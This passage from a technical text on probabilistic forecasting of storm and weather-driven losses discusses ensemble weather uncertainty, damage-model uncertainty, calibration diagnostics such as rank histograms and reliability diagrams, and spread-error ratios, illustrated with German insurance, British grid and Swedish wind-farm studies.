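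The method fails for rare outcomes, because a 99.9% quantile needs thousands of comparable days. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, therefore replace the top of the distribution with a generalised Pareto distribution. Extreme-value theory suggests this shape for the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold. In its usual continuous form, the chance that an outcome already above the threshold exceeds it by more than x is

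(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as the excess grows. Faults come in whole numbers, so Maia and colleagues use a version of the distribution for counts. They let σ vary with the weather but keep ξ constant, because few districts have enough severe days to estimate how both vary.

In 1,000 simulated data sets with a true 99.99% quantile of about 30 faults, their model missed that quantile by about 4 faults and quantile regression alone missed it by 60. That comparison favours their model, because they generated the simulated faults with the same kind of tail as the model uses. On the real network, adding the tail improved the forecasts in most districts, but by much less.

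### Winter storms in 439 German districts

Pardowitz and colleagues used their logistic curves to measure what each source of uncertainty contributes to a forecast. They took the 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's ensemble, up to ten days ahead, and used regression to estimate gusts on a 7-kilometre grid from the coarser forecast winds. They then calculated the probability of a loss in four ways. The last column of the table shows the result of each for the ten-member example, whose mean gust is 30 metres per second, using an invented logistic curve that gives a 31% chance of a loss at 30 metres per second and a 50% chance at 32.

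| Uncertainty included | Calculation | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 if the mean gust passes the critical gust, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Weather only | Share of members whose gust passes the critical gust | 30% |
| Damage only | Logistic curve at the mean gust | 31% |
| Both | Logistic curve for each member, then the average | 36% |

The critical gust is the gust at which the logistic curve reaches 50%. The last row is the mixture formula applied to a single threshold. Pardowitz and colleagues also ran the version with both uncertainties on a post-processed ensemble, after correcting the members' gusts for bias and too little spread.

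The two thresholds are ratios of a district's loss to the insured value of its homes. Districts exceeded the low threshold, 10 cents per million euros insured, on an average of about 21 days per winter half-year. They exceeded the high threshold, one euro per million, on about 3.5 days. Even the high threshold is well short of a catastrophe, at 10,000 euros for a district with 10 billion euros of insured homes.

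They scored forecasts from 2006 to 2009 with the Brier skill score, measured against the long-run frequency of such losses. Forecasts that included neither weather nor damage uncertainty had a little skill on the first day and none after that. For the low threshold, including weather uncertainty alone gave skill up to six days ahead, but including damage uncertainty helped much more. It raised the one-day score from about 0.1 to nearly 0.3 and kept the score positive at every lead time they tested. Adding weather uncertainty as well made little difference until the longest lead times. At nine days, a forecast that included it scored about as well as one issued a day later without it.

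For the high threshold, the forecasts that included both uncertainties were significantly better than all the others even one day ahead. They gained two to three days of lead time over forecasts that included only one. Post-processing the ensemble added another one to two days, mainly at short lead times.

The forecasts that included both uncertainties were also the best calibrated, but they were still not well calibrated. For the high threshold three days ahead, losses occurred in 40% to 60% of the cases with a forecast probability of 30%, depending on the method. Pardowitz and colleagues suspect that the extra losses came from hail, which can accompany the cold front of a severe storm but is not included in their model. Low probabilities were more reliable. With both uncertainties and the post-processed ensemble, a loss followed 0.4% of forecasts below 5%, compared with 3% of the "no loss"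 forecasts made without accounting for uncertainty.

Pardowitz and colleagues also report that, three days ahead, the forecasts without uncertainty caught 3.5% of the losses above the high threshold, while the probabilistic ones could catch 80% with false alarms on fewer than 10% of the days without such a loss. Much of that improvement comes from warning at a lower probability, which the yes-or-no forecasts don't allow. False alarms can still outnumber hits because such losses are rare. In 100 winter days a district has about two, so an 80% hit rate catches 1.6 of them, while a 10% false alarm rate means nearly ten unnecessary warnings, or about six for every hit.

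Pardowitz and colleagues fitted the logistic curves to data from 2006–2011 and the post-processing to data from 2006–2009, then scored forecasts from 2006–2009, so the scores are probably somewhat too good. This overlap should affect the ranking of the four methods less, since all four use the same curves, but it may inflate the gain from post-processing.

### Faults on a British electricity network

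Maia and colleagues built their model for Scottish Power Energy Networks, which runs local electricity networks in central and southern Scotland, north Wales and parts of north-west England. It forecasts the number of faults per day, up to four days ahead, in districts of about 1,000 square kilometres each. They had records from 2010 to 2024 for 11 districts and left out one that had too few faults. They fitted the model to ERA5 weather, holding out one year at a time for testing.

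The first approach, predicting faults on individual circuits, proved extremely difficult. Some circuits had more faults than others over the years, but in severe weather these circuits did about as badly as the rest. High fault totals came from many circuits with a few faults each. Adding up the faults on several hundred circuits therefore removes much of the damage uncertainty.

To make a forecast, Maia and colleagues run the model on ECMWF's 50 perturbed ensemble members and its single high-resolution forecast, and get a distribution of faults from each of the 51. They consider the ensemble slightly too wide in the first day or two, so they give the high-resolution forecast extra weight. Its weight starts equal to that of the 50 members combined, falls steadily to about 40% of the total at one day and 26% at two, and from three days onwards equals that of a single ensemble member.

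They set out a mixture formula for combining the 51 distributions, but then average the quantiles instead, so the forecast median, for example, is the weighted average of the members' medians. This is simple, but it loses uncertainty about the weather. Suppose two equally likely members give about 10 and about 50 faults, each with a standard deviation of 8. The mixture has two separate peaks and a standard deviation of 21.5. If the two distributions have the same shape, averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 30 faults with a standard deviation of 8, as if the weather were certain. This matters little when the members agree, but operators most need to see the uncertainty when a storm may or may not arrive.

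Maia and colleagues checked calibration in each district on the windiest 20% of days, first with ERA5 weather, which tests the damage relation almost by itself, and then with the forecasts. Predictions were well calibrated in both tests in most districts. In three districts they were poorly calibrated in both, so the problem was in the damage relation, and better weather forecasts would not have fixed it. Combining the ensemble with the high-resolution forecast worked better than using either alone, and the high-resolution forecast alone was the worst in most districts. Errors grew only modestly up to four days ahead.

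Control-room engineers have used the forecasts since October 2024. Each district is shown as green, amber or red according to its expected number of faults, and turns red when the chance of a very high count passes 20%. The engineers reported that the forecasts helped them prepare for storms and shortened power cuts. Maia and colleagues give no figures for these benefits and had no comparison group. The trial is therefore good evidence that engineers find the forecasts usable, but only weak evidence that customers got their power back sooner.

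### Which uncertainty dominates

Maia and colleagues cite studies of the University of Connecticut's outage model, which utilities in the north-eastern United States use, as evidence that weather forecast errors contribute only marginally to errors in predicted faults. On this account, most of the error comes from predicting faults from the weather. If that held generally, an ensemble would be of little use in forecasting losses, and money would be better spent on impact models.

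The German results agree for small losses at short lead times but not for larger losses, where leaving out weather uncertainty shortened the lead time by two to three days.

Yang, Cerrai and Anagnostou (2021) also tested the Connecticut group's model by lead time in *The Effect of Lead-Time Weather Forecast Uncertainty on Outage Prediction Modeling*. They trained it on 273 storms and ran it on forecasts for 217 storms, from zero to five days ahead. They compared the outages predicted from each forecast with those predicted from the zero-hour forecast, so the differences came only from the weather forecasts. The differences grew slowly from one to three days ahead and then jumped at four. They conclude that the model filters out some of the weather error at short lead times, and that the weather is the main source of uncertainty at four and five days.

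The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the evidence. Yang and colleagues base it on the weather inputs and the predicted outages having similar relative errors at four and five days, which shows that the model passes weather errors on undiminished. To show that weather errors are larger than damage errors, they would have to compare them with the model's own errors, which averaged 38% for total outages even with analysed weather. Part of the jump also comes from the weather supplier, whose finer regional models join the forecast only in the last 84 hours.

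Another American study also found a break at around three days. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used two AI weather models to predict outages in 2,491 US counties, and measured the share of the actual outage burden in the counties their model ranked highest. That share fell significantly as the lead time increased from three to five days. Within the first three days, it fell significantly only when they excluded outages that had already started.

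Hurricanes are an exception, because their track and strength can be uncertain even a day ahead. *From Forecast to Action* (2025) compares 24-hour outage predictions for a tropical cyclone made from forecast weather with predictions made from the weather that occurred. The predictions made from the actual weather closely matched the recorded outages, while those made from the forecast spread the outages over too wide an area. Errors in the forecast weather made up a substantial share of the total error.

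These results are consistent with each other if the balance depends on both severity and lead time, and a simple calculation shows why it should. Suppose a storm will damage an average of either 4 or 400 houses in a district. The ensemble makes that average uncertain by 15% one day ahead and by 60% five days ahead. The damage curve may be wrong by 20%, and which houses are damaged is a matter of chance. The table shows the share of the total variance that comes from the weather.

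| Expected number of damaged houses | One day ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 54% |
| 400 | 34% | 86% |

With four damaged houses, chance makes the number vary by about two, which outweighs a small error in the gust. With 400, chance matters very little, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the weather and the damage curve. A whole country has more damaged houses than a district, so the scatter between houses is smaller relative to the total, but the errors in the storm's strength and in the curve remain. The percentages are invented, but the pattern matches the German results, in which damage uncertainty dominated for small losses one day ahead and weather uncertainty mattered most for larger losses and longer lead times.

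The damage relation is least certain in the most severe storms, because few past storms are comparable. Zhu, Qiu and Xie (2026), in *OutageDiT*, trained a generative AI model to produce many possible courses of a power cut over seven days. The model works from the observed weather, so its scenarios include uncertainty about damage but not about the weather. Its 90% intervals covered 84% of outcomes overall, and fewer in severe events. Golkar and colleagues' 90% intervals covered only 48% of tropical cyclone events. They had set the interval widths using a year in which no major hurricane struck the mainland United States, but three did in the test year.

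An insurer or network operator can measure how much of the error in its predicted losses comes from the damage relation and how much from the weather forecast. It can run the impact model on the analysed weather of past storms, then on the forecasts issued one, three and five days before them, and compare both sets of estimates with the recorded losses. The error with analysed weather is a fair estimate of the damage uncertainty, although it also includes errors in the analysis and in the loss records. The extra error at each lead time comes from the weather forecast. The test works only if the forecaster fitted the impact model to analysed weather. The scatter of a model fitted to forecasts already includes the forecast errors, so running that model on every member of an ensemble would count them twice.

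## What calibration means for a loss distribution

A forecast that includes both weather and damage uncertainty can still be wrong, and one day's outcome can't show it. If the forecast gives a 12% chance of a loss above 10 million euros and the loss turns out to be 15 million, the forecast may still have been good. To find out, a forecaster has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) starts from the idea that the outcomes should look like random draws from the forecast distributions. Several precise definitions follow from that idea, and a forecast can satisfy some of them and fail others.

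### Rank histograms and the PIT

Suppose the four members of an ensemble give losses of 1, 2, 5 and 9 million euros on one day, and the recorded loss is 6 million. The recorded loss is larger than three of the members, so its rank is 4 out of 5. If the recorded loss and the members come from the same distribution, the recorded loss is equally likely to have any of the five ranks. Over 500 days, each rank should therefore occur about 100 times. A bar chart of these counts is called a rank histogram.

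A continuous forecast distribution has no members to rank, so the forecaster uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast probability of a loss no larger than the recorded one. If the recorded loss was 6 million and the forecast gave a 93% chance of a loss of 6 million or less, the PIT is 0.93. When the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of losses fall below their forecast 10% quantiles, 20% below their 20% quantiles and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

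Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compared them with forecasts that were wrong in known ways. The table gives the share of outcomes expected in each of three parts of the PIT histogram under their settings.

| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
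| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.75 | 17% | 15% | 17% | U |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean 0.5 too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slope |

An underdispersed forecast gives a U-shaped rank histogram because too many outcomes fall above or below nearly all the ensemble members. An overdispersed forecast gives a hump-shaped one. Outcomes collect at the low ranks when forecasts are too high and at the high ranks when forecasts are too low.

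A U-shaped rank histogram can come from an ensemble that is too narrow, but also from conditional bias, meaning a bias that depends on the situation (*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, 2001). Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give an example in which every member swings twice as far from the long-run average as the real weather does. The histogram is U-shaped, but the right correction is to halve each member's distance from the long-run average, which also halves the spread. Adding random noise to the members instead flattened the histogram but made the exaggerated swings even larger.

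### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram tests one threshold at a time, such as a loss above 10 million euros. For each day, the forecaster records the forecast probability of passing the threshold and whether the loss did pass it. The forecaster then groups days with similar probabilities and plots how often the loss passed the threshold in each group against the forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts give points on the diagonal. Pardowitz and colleagues found that losses followed 40% to 60% of their 30% forecasts, which put those points well above the diagonal.

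A comparison of forecast probabilities with observed frequencies can depend on how the forecaster groups the days. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, avoid this by assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises. They sort the days by forecast probability and merge neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls. Suppose five days had forecast probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and only the second and fifth had a large loss. The method merges the second, third and fourth days into one group with a frequency of one third. The first day has a frequency of 0 and the last has a frequency of 1.

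A small ensemble can look unreliable even if its members are random draws from the true distribution. Suppose the chance of a large loss is 5% every day and the ensemble has 51 members. By luck, six members will have a large loss on some days, which gives a forecast of 12%, and none will on others, which gives 0%. A large loss follows 5% of the time in both cases, so the reliability diagram shows a horizontal line even though the rank histogram is flat. Resin and colleagues use the same construction to show that forecasts can be calibrated on average without being calibrated for each forecast issued. The problem shrinks as the ensemble grows, and it matters less when the true chance varies a lot from day to day.

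### Days without losses

On most days the loss is zero in both the forecast and the record, and a recorded zero ties with every ensemble member at zero. Dry days cause the same problem for rainfall forecasts. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) breaks these ties at random. If the observation and k members are zero, the observation's rank is a random whole number from 1 to k + 1. If ties always went to the lowest rank, too many zero-loss days would get that rank and the forecasts would look far too high.

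For a forecast distribution F and a recorded loss Y, the matching rule is the randomised PIT,

Z = F(Y−) + U × [F(Y) − F(Y−)],

where F(Y−) is the forecast probability of a loss strictly below Y and U is a random number between 0 and 1. When there is no loss, Z is a random number between 0 and the forecast probability of no loss. The same rule works for fault counts, where ties are also common.

Random tie-breaking is fair, but it can make a poor forecast look good. Suppose that on 950 of 1,000 days the forecast is certain of no loss, and none occurs. Random tie-breaking spreads these days evenly, so each tenth of the PIT histogram receives about 95 of them. On the other 50 days, all stormy, 20 losses land in the highest tenth, where there should be about 5. The highest bar then has 115 days and the others about 98 each. Chance alone typically makes a bar of 100 vary by 9 or 10, so the histogram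 looks acceptable even though the forecast is badly calibrated on the stormy days, when the losses occur.

The forecaster can test the occurrence and the size of losses separately. A reliability diagram shows whether losses of any size occur as often as forecast. For the days with a loss y, the forecaster can then calculate the PIT from the forecast distribution of the loss given that there is one,

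[F(y) − F(0)] / [1 − F(0)].

These values should also be uniform. Using only days with a loss doesn't bias the test, because the forecast distribution is also restricted to positive losses. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula above high thresholds, because a flat histogram doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts of extremes.

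The record and the forecast also need the same cut-off for zero. *IRENE* (2026), on rain forecasts for Italy, sets every intensity below 0.037 millimetres per hour to zero in both the observations and the forecasts. An insurer's claims file may contain no losses below the deductible, while the impact model predicts a loss of 40 euros on a breezy day. Without a common cut-off, such days would look like overforecasts.

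### Four definitions, from weak to strong

Write F(t) for the forecast probability that the loss Y is at most t. Marginal calibration means that the average forecast distribution matches the long-run distribution of losses:

average of F(t) = P(Y ≤ t), for every t.

Probabilistic calibration means that the PIT is uniform:

P(Z ≤ u) = u, for every u between 0 and 1.

Threshold calibration means that probabilities match frequencies at every loss threshold, so every reliability diagram follows the diagonal:

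P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t), for every t.

Auto-calibration is the strongest of the four, and conditions on the whole forecast distribution instead of one probability from it:

P(Y ≤ t | F) = F(t), for every t.

A forecast is auto-calibrated if, across all days with exactly the same predicted loss distribution, the recorded losses follow that distribution. Auto-calibration implies threshold, marginal and probabilistic calibration. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, but neither marginal nor probabilistic calibration implies the other.

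*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares several imaginary forecasters in a simulation. Each day, μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The outcome can represent the logarithm of the loss, with a large μ on a stormy day. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the right distribution every day.

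The uninformative forecaster from the first section issues the long-run distribution every day, which here is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. This forecaster meets all four definitions, including auto-calibration, because there is only one forecast and the outcomes follow it. The forecast differs from the ideal one only in being less sharp, with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1.

A third forecaster mixes the right distribution half and half with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down with equal probability each day. The PIT histogram is exactly flat. On days with an upward shift, 17% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 3% in the highest, and these shares swap on the other days. Only separate histograms for the two kinds of day reveal the biases. The average forecast distribution is also too wide, with a variance of 2.5 instead of 2, so a check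 of marginal calibration would detect the error.

A forecaster who issues a normal distribution with mean −μ when the true mean is μ fails in the opposite way. The average forecast distribution exactly matches the overall distribution of outcomes, but the PIT histogram has a deep U shape.

Gneiting and Resin give a more worrying example, restated here in terms of losses. The forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often, and the table compares each with the losses that follow it.

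| Forecast chance of no, small and large loss | Actual frequency of no, small and large loss |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The average forecast is right, the randomised PIT is uniform, and the reliability diagrams lie on the diagonal. For example, a large loss follows 25% of the forecasts that give it a 25% chance. But it follows 40% of the forecasts in the first row and 10% of those in the second. An insurer who bought reinsurance based on the 25% would therefore pay the wrong price on both kinds of day.

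When there are only three possible forecasts, the forecaster can check each row, but real loss distributions are almost never the same on two days, so auto-calibration is very difficult to test. Forecasters therefore test weaker properties on well-chosen groups of days.

Auto-calibration only requires the right distribution given the information in the forecast. If an operator's fault forecast ignores soil moisture, it can be auto-calibrated over all days and still be too low on every day when the ground is wet, because trees fall more easily then. A stricter standard would require the right distribution given everything the forecaster could have known, including soil moisture.

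### From a gust to a portfolio total

At a single site, a damage curve that rises with the gust does not change where the observation ranks in the ensemble. If the observed gust is above 40 of the 51 members, the loss modelled from it is above 40 of the 51 modelled losses. The rank histogram of modelled loss is therefore the same as that of the gust, apart from ties where the curve is flat. But the same slope in the histogram can correspond to a much larger percentage error in the loss than in the gust. In the earlier ten-member example, 2 metres per second of extra wind raised the mean loss by 52%.

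Converting wind speed to turbine output doesn't preserve ranks, because output falls to zero in very strong winds. Suppose three members forecast 20, 22 and 24 metres per second and the wind reaches 27. The observed wind ranks highest, but the turbine has shut down, so its output ranks lowest.

Forecasts with a flat histogram at every site can still have a U-shaped histogram for the total loss. Suppose an insurer covers ten districts, and the loss in each has a standard deviation of 1 in both the forecast and reality. In reality, the losses in any two districts have a correlation of 0.3, but the ensemble members treat them as independent. The total loss then has a true variance of 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37, but a forecast variance of 10. If the totals are roughly normal, about half of them fall outside the forecast's central 80% interval, when only 20% should. If the ensemble has too much correlation,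 the histogram is hump-shaped instead.

Statisticians test the joint pattern with a pre-rank function, which turns a forecast for many places into one number that can be ranked (*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, 2023). The insurer's total loss is a natural choice, but losses forecast too high in the north can cancel losses forecast too low in the south, so the insurer should also test regional totals.

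Leaving out damage uncertainty gives a U-shaped histogram of where recorded losses fall within the forecast distribution, even when the weather ensemble is perfect. If weather and damage contribute equally to the variance of the log loss and the forecast includes only the weather, about 36% of recorded losses fall outside its central 80% interval. At a short lead time, when the weather contributes perhaps a tenth as much variance as the damage, the share rises to about 70%.

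The forecaster can locate such a fault by ranking both the loss modelled from the analysed weather and the recorded loss against the same ensemble members. The modelled loss tests the weather ensemble, including its spatial pattern, because the same damage relation is applied to the analysis and the members. The recorded loss tests the whole forecast, including the damage relation. If the rank histogram is flat for the modelled loss and U-shaped for the recorded loss, the forecast is missing damage uncertainty or its damage relation has a bias that varies from storm to storm.

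### Errors that cancel

Two faults can also hide each other. In the invented example below, the ensemble has half the correct weather variance at every lead time, and the impact model assumes twice the true damage variance. All variances are for the logarithm of the loss, which is normally distributed and has the correct forecast mean.

| Lead time | Weather variance, true and forecast | Damage variance, true and forecast | Total, true and forecast | Losses outside the 80% interval |
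|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.6 and 1.05 | 9% |
| 3 days | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 20% |
| 5 days | 3.0 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 28% |

The loss forecast is much too wide one day ahead and too narrow at five days. Pooling all three lead times hides this, because 19% of losses fall outside the interval overall, which is close to the nominal rate. The forecast has the right width at three days only because two errors offset each other, so an upgrade that fixed the weather ensemble would make it too wide at that lead time.

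Dirkson and Buehner found a similar balance in the Canadian weather service's operational ensemble. They examined temperature forecasts made five days ahead, roughly 800 metres above sea level, for one summer. Over the south-eastern United States, the members varied too much from day to day and varied together too much. After they subtracted the mean bias, the rank histogram was approximately flat and the spread of the members matched their errors. The ensemble still overestimated the probability of very warm days.

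In one of their simulations, for example, when the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the true value averages only about 1.6 above. Unusually cold forecasts are too cold in the same way, and the opposite errors cancel in the histogram. An insurer with such an ensemble would get a flat histogram but overestimate nearly every large storm.

### Choosing which days to test together

Errors can cancel in a combined histogram, so it is useful to make separate histograms for each lead time, for winter and summer, and for days with high and low forecast losses. A calibrated forecast should pass this check in each group. The forecaster must define the groups using only what was known when the forecast was issued, such as the ensemble's mean loss. Splitting by ensemble mean tilts the histograms slightly when the ensemble is small, because a high mean is partly due to chance, but the effect is usually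 minor with 51 members.

Grouping days by the recorded loss makes good forecasts look bad. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster has a flat PIT histogram over all days. But on the 10% of days with the highest outcomes, 47% of the PIT values are above 0.9, so an analyst looking only at those days would wrongly conclude that the forecasts are far too low. This happens partly because selecting days with extreme outcomes favors days when the outcome was worse than anyone could have predicted.

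*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with an AI model that forecasts rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead. The model appeared to forecast too little rain on test cases chosen to include extra rain, but it forecast too much light rain on a representative sample. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection recovered the representative scores. This method works only if every case has a known chance of selection above zero.

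Catalogues of damaging storms don't meet that condition. A catalogue that includes only storms with at least 200 million euros of insured losses, as the PERILS record did for many years, leaves out every storm that was forecast to cost 500 million and then missed the coast. An insurer needs to keep all its forecasts, including those for days without damage.

### How much evidence there is

A 51-member ensemble has 52 possible ranks, so a winter of 180 days gives an average of about 3.5 outcomes per rank. The standard deviation of each count is nearly 2, so the histogram will look ragged even for a perfectly calibrated forecast. Merging the ranks into four groups of 13 gives about 45 outcomes each, with a standard deviation of about 6. This makes a U shape or a slope easier to recognise, but the forecaster can no longer see faults confined to the highest few ranks.

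The usual test for flatness, the chi-squared test, adds up (count − expected count)² / expected count over the groups. Suppose an insurer tests only the 30 stormiest forecasts of the winter, and the four groups contain 4, 5, 8 and 13 losses. The statistic is 6.5, below the 7.8 needed to reject flatness at the 5% level, even though the counts rise from each group to the next. Splitting the record more finely to expose cancelling errors leaves fewer losses in each histogram, which makes a real slope harder to detect.

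The chi-squared test also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and the weather on successive days isn't. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) reports that a standard test which ignores the correlation rejects reliable forecasts too often. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, simulated 1,000 successive forecasts and outcomes from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 from one step to the next. One of the histograms sloped clearly enough to suggest a bias, although there was none. For real forecasts at 90 American weather stations, they estimated how much each bar could vary by resampling whole seasons of about three months, which preserves the day-to-day correlation.

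A forecaster who looks at the histogram every week will eventually see an alarming one by chance. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses e-values, which measure accumulated evidence against calibration and remain valid under repeated checks. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the e-value ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%. For ECMWF's raw ensemble at weather stations, the method used the first year to estimate the histogram's shape, then needed only a few more observations to reject flatness. Large faults can therefore show up quickly, at least for weather variables observed daily.

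Correlation between places reduces the evidence further, because one storm affects many districts. Suppose an insurer measures the share of 100 districts whose losses exceed the forecast's 90% quantile in a storm, and these exceedances have a correlation of 0.3 between districts. The 100 districts then provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about three, independent ones. Claims from 100 districts in ten storms are therefore equivalent to about 33 independent outcomes, not 1,000. The insurer should resample whole storms to judge how far its histogram could differ from flat by chance.

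## Does the spread match the errors?

A rank histogram uses only the order of the members and the outcome. A more common check also uses the sizes of the differences, comparing an ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of the members around their mean) with the typical error of that mean. If the wind forecasts have a spread of 2 metres per second, their mean should typically miss the observed wind by about 2 metres per second.

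### The spread-error identity

Suppose that on a given day the M members and the observation are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance s². The observation differs from μ by an amount whose mean square is s². The ensemble mean differs from μ by an amount whose mean square is only s²/M, because averaging M independent draws divides the variance by M. These differences are independent, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is their sum, s² + s²/M. The variance of the members, calculated by dividing by M − 1, equals s² on average. Over many days, therefore,

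mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (M + 1)/M × mean ensemble variance.

Dirkson and Buehner explain that the result holds, even without independence, if swapping the observation with any member would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

The spread-error ratio is the square root of the right-hand side divided by the square root of the left. Forecasters usually read a ratio below 1 as underdispersion and a ratio above 1 as overdispersion. A ratio of 0.5 means that the members have only a quarter of the variance needed to match the errors. A constant bias also lowers the ratio, because its square adds to the mean squared error, so many forecasters subtract the mean bias first.

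Small mistakes in the calculation can make a perfect ensemble look miscalibrated. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) divides the ensemble variance by M and corrects for this with a factor of √((M + 1)/(M − 1)). Without that factor, a perfect ten-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.90. Averaging the daily standard deviations instead of the variances is also a mistake. If the spread is 1 on one day and 7 on the next, the root of the mean variance is 5 but the mean standard deviation is 4, which gives a perfect ensemble a ratio of 0.8.

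The identity concerns averages, and you can learn very little about a single day's spread from that day's error. With a large, perfect ensemble and a normal distribution, the error is less than 0.13 times the spread on one day in ten and more than 1.64 times the spread on another one in ten. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a forecast of the error based on the spread should itself be a probability distribution. According to *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998), the day-to-day correlation between spread and error need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, and the spread should be most informative when it is unusually large or small. An insurer should therefore take notice of an exceptionally wide ensemble, but can't conclude much from a modest difference between two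 ordinary ones.

The spread of the best weather ensembles matches their errors well when averaged over enough forecasts. *Flow-Dependent Reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) found that ECMWF's ensemble largely satisfied the spread-error relationship. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) shows the ECMWF ensemble's spread-error ratio within a few percent of 1 from the third day for all the main variables except temperature near the ground.

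Results for AI ensembles are more mixed. *U-Cast* (2026), which introduces a small AI model that needs little compute, reports that its ensemble is too narrow for surface wind and pressure at short and medium lead times, while GenCast is among the better-dispersed models in the same comparison. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares two ten-member versions of a regional AI model. The version trained on the CRPS had a better spread-error ratio, but the diffusion version kept sharper and more coherent storms. The diffusion version could well be the better choice for forecasting storm damage, despite its worse ratio.

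### Spread on the loss scale

The identity also holds for losses, because if the members and the observation come from the same distribution, so do the losses that a single impact model calculates from them. But a few members and a few storms determine both sides of the equation.

In the ten-member example, removing the strongest member reduces the spread of the gusts from 6.2 to 4.4 metres per second, or nearly 30%. It reduces the spread of the losses from 18.1 to 4.4 million euros, or about 75%, and their variance by a factor of 17. (The 18.1 is slightly larger than the 17.2 given earlier for the same losses because the spread calculation divides by M − 1.) The loss spread of an ensemble this size therefore depends mainly on whether it happens to include one extreme member.

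A perfect ensemble can also get a poor ratio over a whole winter. Suppose the winter has one damaging storm, the storm's true loss is equally likely to be any of the ten values, and losses on other days are negligible. The winter's ratio then has a 90% chance of being above 2.3, which would make the ensemble look very overdispersed. Otherwise, the loss is 58 million and the ratio is 0.38.

With normally distributed errors, it takes about 50 independent forecasts to estimate the mean squared error with a standard error of 20% of its value. If the losses follow a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, it takes about 1,000, and few insurers have records of that many independent storms.

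Taking logarithms of the losses makes the spread depend less on the strongest member. If the forecaster first adds one million euros to each loss, because zero has no logarithm, dropping the strongest member reduces the spread by 31%, about as much as for the gusts. The ratio of spread to error then mostly tests percentage errors, and the result depends somewhat on the amount added. An ensemble can pass this test and still have the wrong spread in euros for the largest storms.

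An ensemble's spread can match its errors for wind speed but not for loss, because the loss depends on the whole distribution of gusts and not only on its mean and variance. Suppose five members forecast gusts of 24.1 metres per second and five forecast 35.9. The mean is 30 and the spread 6.2, as in the original example. But half the members have no loss and half have a loss of 12.8 million, so the spread of the losses is 6.8 million instead of 18.1 million. If the original ten gusts represent the true distribution, this ensemble passes the test for wind but is far too narrow for losses. Also, most days in a wind test have no damage, so a good ratio for wind may be weak evidence about the few days that do.

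Recorded losses include damage uncertainty, so the forecaster must add it before making the comparison. If each member supplies the expected loss for its weather, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

(M + 1)/M × variance of the members' expected losses + average damage variance.

For the example storm, damage uncertainty raised the standard deviation of the loss from 17.2 to 25.6 million euros. A large, perfect weather ensemble run through a single damage curve would have a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.67 when checked against recorded losses. The missing spread comes from damage uncertainty, so widening the weather ensemble to raise the ratio would distort a correct weather forecast.

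### Icing losses at Swedish wind farms

Molinder, Körnich and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of wind power production losses in cold climates*, compared the spread of an ensemble with the output that real wind turbines lost when ice distorted the shape of their blades. They forecast this loss for the next day at three Swedish wind farms, over about two weeks in the winter of 2011–2012.

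They used an 11-member ensemble from a weather model with a 2.5-kilometre grid. An icing model calculated how much ice each member's weather would deposit, and a statistical model turned ice and wind into a percentage loss of output. They also tried the neighbourhood method, which treats the forecasts at the 25 grid points nearest the wind farm as equally likely, because the weather model may correctly forecast a small cloud but put it in the wrong place. Combining the two methods gave 275 forecasts.

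| Method | Error in forecast loss (percentage points) | Error in forecast output (MW, for a 2 MW turbine) |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 26 | 0.49 |
| Members averaged before the icing model | 29 | 0.47 |
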